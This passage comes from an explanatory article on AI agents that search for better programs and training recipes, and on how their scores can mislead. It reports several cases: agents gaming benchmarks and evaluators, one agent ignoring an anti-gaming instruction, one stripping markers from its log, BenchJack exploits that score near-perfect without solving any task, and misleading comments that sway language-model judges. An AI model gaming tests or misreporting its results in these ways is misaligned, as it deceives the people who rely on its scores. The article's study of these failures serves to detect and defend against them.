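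The five-minute limit could also favor changes that help only in short runs. Garry's List reproduces a chart from the project showing that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. One of the first halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, which allows more updates in five minutes. A setting chosen for that reason might not suit a training run of several weeks.

Many teams have since built similar loops. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes one that LinkedIn uses on its production training systems. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) uses one to match transcripts of Quran recitations to verses. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports gains on all three of its starting recipes. The gains came mostly from combining known techniques, and none of the agents' ideas were as new as the transformer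 was when it was introduced.

These teams protect their scores in different ways. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent writes a complete training script in every iteration and may choose any loss function, but no agent can change the evaluator. Otherwise, an agent could lower the reported loss by redefining it. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a search for prediction models that are easy to interpret, relies partly on the prompt, which tells the agent not to memorise the test answers. Such an instruction may reduce gaming, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent ignored a similar one.

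### How a held-out set wears out

Karpathy's validation text is held out from the model's training but not from the search. Each time the agent keeps or undoes a change because of the validation loss, a little information about that text enters the training file. The same happens with any held-out set if people or programs use results on it to decide what to try next.

As an extreme example, suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions with secret answers and reports only the number correct. Someone starts with random guesses, which get about 50 right, then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the total. After 100 more submissions, every answer is correct, but nobody has learned anything about the subject. An evolutionary search can do the same thing more slowly and less neatly, without anyone intending it.

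Luck also raises the best score when there is no such feedback, as in the earlier model where each score is the sum of a value and an error. If an agent can solve a share p of all possible tasks, its score on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a true success rate of p = 0.3 and n = 50 tasks, the standard error σ is about 6.5 percentage points. The best of 80 equally good agents would score about 2.4σ above the true rate, or 46% instead of 30%. With 500 tasks, it would score only about 35%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is smaller than the 16-point gap calculated for 50 tasks, probably in part because its agents were not equally good and many never attempted all 50 tasks.

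This effect grows slowly without feedback. Increasing the number of equally good agents from 80 to 8,000 would raise the best score on 50 tasks from 46% to about 55%. In the yes-or-no example, where feedback was available, 100 further attempts were enough for a perfect score.

The most reliable remedy is to test on fresh cases that had no influence on the search. This also takes the most work, because someone has to write or collect the cases, and they stop being fresh once a team acts on the results. A held-out set, such as the matrix shapes that Google kept out of its search for tile sizes, works best if the team uses it only once, after choosing the final program.

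If a team needs results more often, it can limit what each one reveals. In the yes-or-no example, rounding the total to the nearest ten would hide the effect of most single changes. A benchmark's operator can also cap the number of submissions, or report a new score only if it beats the old one by more than chance would explain. These measures slow overfitting to the benchmark but don't prevent it.

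Reporting the number of trials is easy, and it lets readers estimate how much of a score may be luck, though it doesn't make the score more accurate. For example, the estimate of six useless changes in Karpathy's search is possible only because he reported all 700 experiments and not just the 20 successes. The count should include abandoned runs and earlier versions of the search, since they also used the test.

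### Flaws in the benchmarks themselves

Fresh cases and honest counts do not help if the test code gives full marks for unsolved tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such flaws with BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for eight kinds of flaw, and then builds an exploit meant to score as high as possible without solving any task. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and may use only the information and actions available to a model being tested.

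The team audited ten benchmarks with 8,614 tasks, covering areas such as software engineering, web browsing and desktop computing. The benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, the version used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit got a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose varied tasks are harder to exploit all at once.

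The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affect either one task or all of them. One flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that affect one each. The major flaws were most often of two kinds. Either the benchmark did not properly separate the agent from the evaluator, or the evaluator relied on output that the agent could alter. The agent that removed the markers from its log exploited a flaw of the second kind.

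Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones in the repaired versions. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. If the agent and the evaluator run in the same environment, closing one loophole leaves many others, so the designers would have to separate the two.

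Repeated repairs worked better on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which had sounder designs. After three rounds, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

The audit does not show that published scores came from exploits, but this has happened. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4%. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the official solutions in the projects' records of past changes.

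### Gains that carry over

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the gains often carry over to other tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench search and tested it on Polyglot, which played no part in that search. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Neither stored answers nor an exploit specific to SWE-bench could have produced that gain.

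The transfer was much weaker in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. If the team used 200 tasks, as in its other transfer tests, the difference is nine tasks, which could easily be chance. A Polyglot exercise mostly requires writing one file from scratch, so tools for finding and fixing a fault spread over several files would do little to raise an agent's score during the search.

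The evolved code also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 33.0% and 23.0%. These tests show that the improvements do not depend on one model's quirks, but they are weaker evidence against overfitting to the benchmark's tasks because the search used the same benchmark.

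In another test, the team ran the search only on Polyglot's Python tasks, then tried the best agent on other programming languages. That agent did about as well as one evolved on all the languages, and much better than the starting agent. A tool that edits files more precisely is useful in any language, whereas FunSearch's packing rules depend on item sizes, which change from one warehouse to the next.

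Each successful transfer is evidence only for the kind of change tested. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents only on programming benchmarks, and even the larger of Karpathy's two models is tiny compared with commercial ones.

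## When the score comes from a learned model or a language-model judge

A coding benchmark checks each task by running code. For many goals, such a check is impossible to write or impractical to run often. Some searches therefore take their scores from a model that estimates quality. This can be a neural network trained on earlier results or people's preferences, or a language model asked to rate or compare outputs (a language-model judge).

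One reason is that direct evaluation can take a long time. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different evaluations take. A computer can check AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm in less than a millisecond, and its arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one in 0.6 seconds. Simulating a new way to control congestion in a large network takes 11 to 27 hours, and even a shortened test of a fast-charging method on a physical battery takes about four days. Testing 1,000 charging methods one after another would take 11 years.

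Another reason is that some qualities, such as simplicity, novelty or helpfulness, have no exact check. A task may also have an exact check that every early program fails, so selection cannot use it to rank them.

### Language-model ratings in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can add a language-model judge's rating to a program's other scores, and it can also discard programs that fail the judge's criterion. Novikov and colleagues did not test either use in their ablations, so the effect on the results is unknown.

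A language-model judge's rating is riskier when it counts as a score than when it only filters programs. In Novikov and colleagues' image-classifier example, one program scores 0.862 for accuracy and 0.387 for a measure of error, and the prompt also lists their average, 0.624. Suppose a user adds a simplicity rating and averages all three. Raising the rating from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the average as much as raising accuracy by 40 percentage points, which is impossible from 86.2%. A code comment praising the program's elegance might be enough to sway the judge. If the judge only filters programs, the same comment could get a program accepted, but it would not rank the program above others that passed.

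Novikov and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, another Google system that uses evolutionary methods. AI Co-Scientist uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, rank them and review the literature, and it states both the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language. Novikov and colleagues argue that scoring code by running it largely avoids false but plausible text, and so lets AlphaEvolve continue for many steps.

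The number of selections matters because later candidates inherit earlier mistakes. If each selection had a 10% chance of accepting a false improvement, a line of 15 selections would have about a 21% chance of avoiding them all. Novikov and colleagues add that the two approaches could be combined.

### How a higher score can mean a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of selecting too strongly for a learned score. They studied reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, used those models to select answers, and scored the selected answers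 with the gold model.

One selection method was best-of-n sampling, a form of repeated sampling in which the small reward model picks its favourite of n answers. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The results fit the formula

R(d) = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the average gold score of the selected answers, on a scale where the language model's ordinary answers average 0. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model normally writes. It is 0 when n is 1. The constants a and b depend on the small reward model, and b is lower when that model is larger.

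For invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives these results.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Choosing from 10,000 answers here gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 10. With about 24 million to choose from, the selected answer is no better than one picked at random, although the small reward model gives it an extremely high score.

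Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

Independent, normally distributed errors would exaggerate the gain but could not cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

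### How much more data helps

Better training data for the reward model delays the fall, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and let each reward model choose from n answers, with n up to 8,192. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

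This peak rose roughly linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, a line in ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both quantities grow very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The team derives the square root from a simple model. Suppose that the values of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even a perfect reward model could therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M answers, whose expected advantage over an average answer is at most

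σ · √(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This limit is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Assuming independence is pessimistic for programs, because testing one packing rule also gives information about similar rules.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, KL is close to ln n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team that wants to choose from a million answers instead of a thousand would then need about a thousand times as many comparisons.

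### From best-of-n to evolution

These formulas need not hold for evolutionary program search, because each program builds on ones that the search has already selected. Suppose a search makes 15 improvements in a row and picks each from 100 candidates. Each choice has a KL divergence of about 3.6, so the total could reach 54. A single choice from the same number of candidates, 1,500, would give only 6.3. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of how far an evolutionary search has moved from ordinary programs.

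Putting 54 into the best-of-n formula would not solve this. Gao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, where each step likewise starts from the result of the one before, and found a different formula:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d).

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of the gold score against the small reward model's score. The team did not test evolutionary search, and it warns that its formulas may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

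Liu and colleagues describe a similar failure in a search for versions of green fluorescent protein. They trained a model on sequences close to the natural one to predict brightness, then used it to guide a wider search without updating it. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9, the same pattern as in best-of-n sampling. This search changed protein sequences rather than programs, and a single example cannot establish a general formula.

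### Exploits without a failed test

Strict evaluators can also be exploited, but the exploits are usually easier to confirm. If a kernel returns zeros instead of multiplying matrices, anyone can multiply the matrices and show that the output is wrong. That example then becomes a test that later kernels must pass. If misleading comments lead a judge to rate a convoluted program as simple, the program still runs without an error and passes every test. People may disagree about whether the rating is wrong, so there may be no clear failure to turn into a test.

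Users can't detect the problem from the score itself either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Without the gold model, the team would have seen what looked like steady progress.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the same misleading comment raises both judges' scores, their agreement is not evidence that the program is good. Gao and colleagues' results may have a similar problem, because their gold and small reward models shared an architecture. They list correlated reward models as one reason the results may not carry over to human judges. The experiment would have missed the harm from any mistakes the two models shared.

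People can also reward something that only looks right, so asking them directly doesn't remove the problem. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball. A reward model that predicted those people's ratings perfectly would have rewarded the same trick. Catching the trick would require checking whether the hand was holding the ball, for instance by looking from another angle.

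### Janus keeps the expensive test

Fresh judgments can correct a learned score during a search. Gao and colleagues analyse a scheme in which people label new answers from time to time and the developers retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds raises the final gold score by

b · d · ln k.

Their formula therefore predicts that going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The team did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point as the rounds become very short.

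Janus applies a similar idea to program search when the real test takes a lot of resources to run. Like AlphaEvolve, it evolves programs, but it also evolves evaluators that take fewer resources to run and predict how those programs will do in the real test. A language model writes each evaluator as code, drawing on subject knowledge. In the battery task, for example, an evolved evaluator uses peak temperature and several signs of ageing. Janus uses results from the real test to set the adjustable numbers in each evaluator's code and to decide whether to keep it.

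Janus prefers evaluators that place the best programs near the top of their rankings, even if their other predictions are poor, because only highly ranked programs are likely to get the expensive test. It also keeps a separate record of how each evaluator performs on each group of similar programs. An evaluator's credit for a group is

credit = (1 − w) · F + w · g, where w = m/(m + κ).

F measures how well the evaluator ranks the stored results, and g measures how often and by how much the programs the evaluator recommended in that group improved on the best so far. m is the number of those programs that have had the expensive test, and κ is a constant. If κ is 5, g gets half the weight after five tests and 80% after 20. When expensive tests are rare, m grows slowly, so Janus relies for longer on how well the evaluator ranked older programs.

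Janus uses the predicted scores only to help decide which programs get the full test. A program can become a parent only after that test confirms it is valid, and Janus then discards the prediction. If the evaluators that predict scores overrate a program, they waste one full test, but the result helps to correct them. Underrating is harder to detect, since a good program that every evaluator underrates might never get tested. Janus therefore also sends some new programs to the full test without ranking them first.

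Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a simpler version that evolved only the task programs and gave every candidate the expensive test. The table shows how many expensive tests each version needed to reach 99% of the simpler version's final improvement.

| Task | Without cheap evaluators | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a network queue | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
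| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

On average, Janus needed 59% fewer resource-intensive tests. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per test, which is worthwhile if a test takes hours but not if it takes a second. Each method had only three runs per task, so the exact reduction is uncertain.

Another version used a language model directly as the judge. Its prompt contained the code and real results of up to 50 earlier programs, and it predicted the quality of each new one. This version made less progress than Janus over the allotted tests on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens per real test. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long prompts may have obscured the relevant evidence. An evaluator written as code also has the advantage that its numbers can be adjusted to fit new results without a new prompt for every candidate.

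Keeping the evaluators up to date also seems to matter. On the wavelength-separation task, Janus improved the starting program's score by an average of 656%. The improvement was 430% when the evaluators did not evolve, and 383% when credit was not updated after each expensive test. The difference between these two weakened versions is small compared with the variation between runs, so it does not show which feature matters more.

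Every program that can become a parent has been scored by the resource-intensive test, so running that test less often should slow the search without filling the population with exploits. But it also leaves less data for correcting the evaluators that use fewer resources. In a battery experiment with a weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus finished ahead of the simpler version but made less progress when averaged over the whole budget. Liu and colleagues think the weaker model wrote less useful evaluators and programs early on, and that Janus recovered as real results accumulated.

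The anchor in these experiments was a simulation. For batteries, the expensive test simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and used a formula to predict how long the battery would last. For network queues, the program made its decisions in a simple model and a detailed simulator then replayed them, so the program never reacted to the traffic in the detailed simulation. Janus reduced the number of simulations needed, but programs could still exploit any flaws in the simulator. For a quality such as helpfulness, the expensive test would have to be people's judgments, which programs can also exploit.

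### MEMENTO chooses an evaluator by vote

In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) choose an evaluator before the main search and keep it fixed. Their system evolves programs that control simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm must move a tower of four cubes from one container to another without placing a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, a household robot must put an apple in a microwave, switch it on, and put bread in a fridge.

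The simulator can check exactly whether a robot has finished, but that check cannot guide the search while every program fails, so MEMENTO needs an evaluator that credits partial progress. MEMENTO runs the first control program ten times and has a language model write eight evaluators, which each score the same ten recorded runs. Language-model judges compare the evaluators and cast ten votes. The language model then writes eight variants of the winner for the next vote. After five rounds, MEMENTO freezes the winner and uses it to score every later control program.

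The judges have little evidence. In a separate test, Sygkounas and colleagues generated 24 control programs without evolution, and the best one never completed either task, so the judges probably chose the evaluator without seeing how it scored a successful run.

Voting can correct random mistakes. If each of ten judgments independently had a 70% chance of favouring the better of two evaluators, that evaluator would get a majority about 85% of the time and tie another 10% of the time. But ten judgments from the same model may share mistakes, and if a misleading description sways that model every time, taking more votes doesn't help.

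The chosen evaluators worked well in these experiments. The final programs reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1 on the cube task and completed it in 97% of runs. On the household task, they averaged 0.98 and always succeeded. Across 54 selected programs for each task, from MEMENTO and two other search methods, score and success rate had a correlation of 0.92 for the cubes and 0.87 for the household task. Many of these programs came from successive generations of the same search run, so they count as fewer than 54 independent cases. Each search run tried only 120 new programs, far fewer than FunSearch's million, so it had little chance to find a rare exploit.

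When the team replaced the chosen evaluator with a single one that had not gone through the voting rounds, no run completed either task, and average scores stayed low, at 0.42 for the cubes and 0.33 for the household task. Programs that exploited the evaluator would have scored high without finishing, so it more likely gave poor guidance. The comparison does not show how much the judges contributed, because they had up to 40 evaluators to choose from over five rounds, and a simpler way of choosing might have worked too.

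MEMENTO's evaluator is tied to actual results only at the start, through the first program's recorded runs and success rate. The system records later success rates but does not use them in the search. Suppose the evaluator gave credit for every legal move of a cube. The first program might never make a second move, so its recorded runs would not reveal the flaw. A later program could earn credit by moving the smallest cube back and forth, and the search would keep it. Someone would have to check the recorded success rate to see the problem.

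Sygkounas and colleagues tested the best cube program on a physical robot arm, after adjusting some of its settings for the real equipment. It completed the task in nine of ten trials, and the one failure came from an error in locating the objects. The researchers did not test whether the evaluator needs to change when later programs fail in new ways, but they suggest updating it with recordings of those programs.
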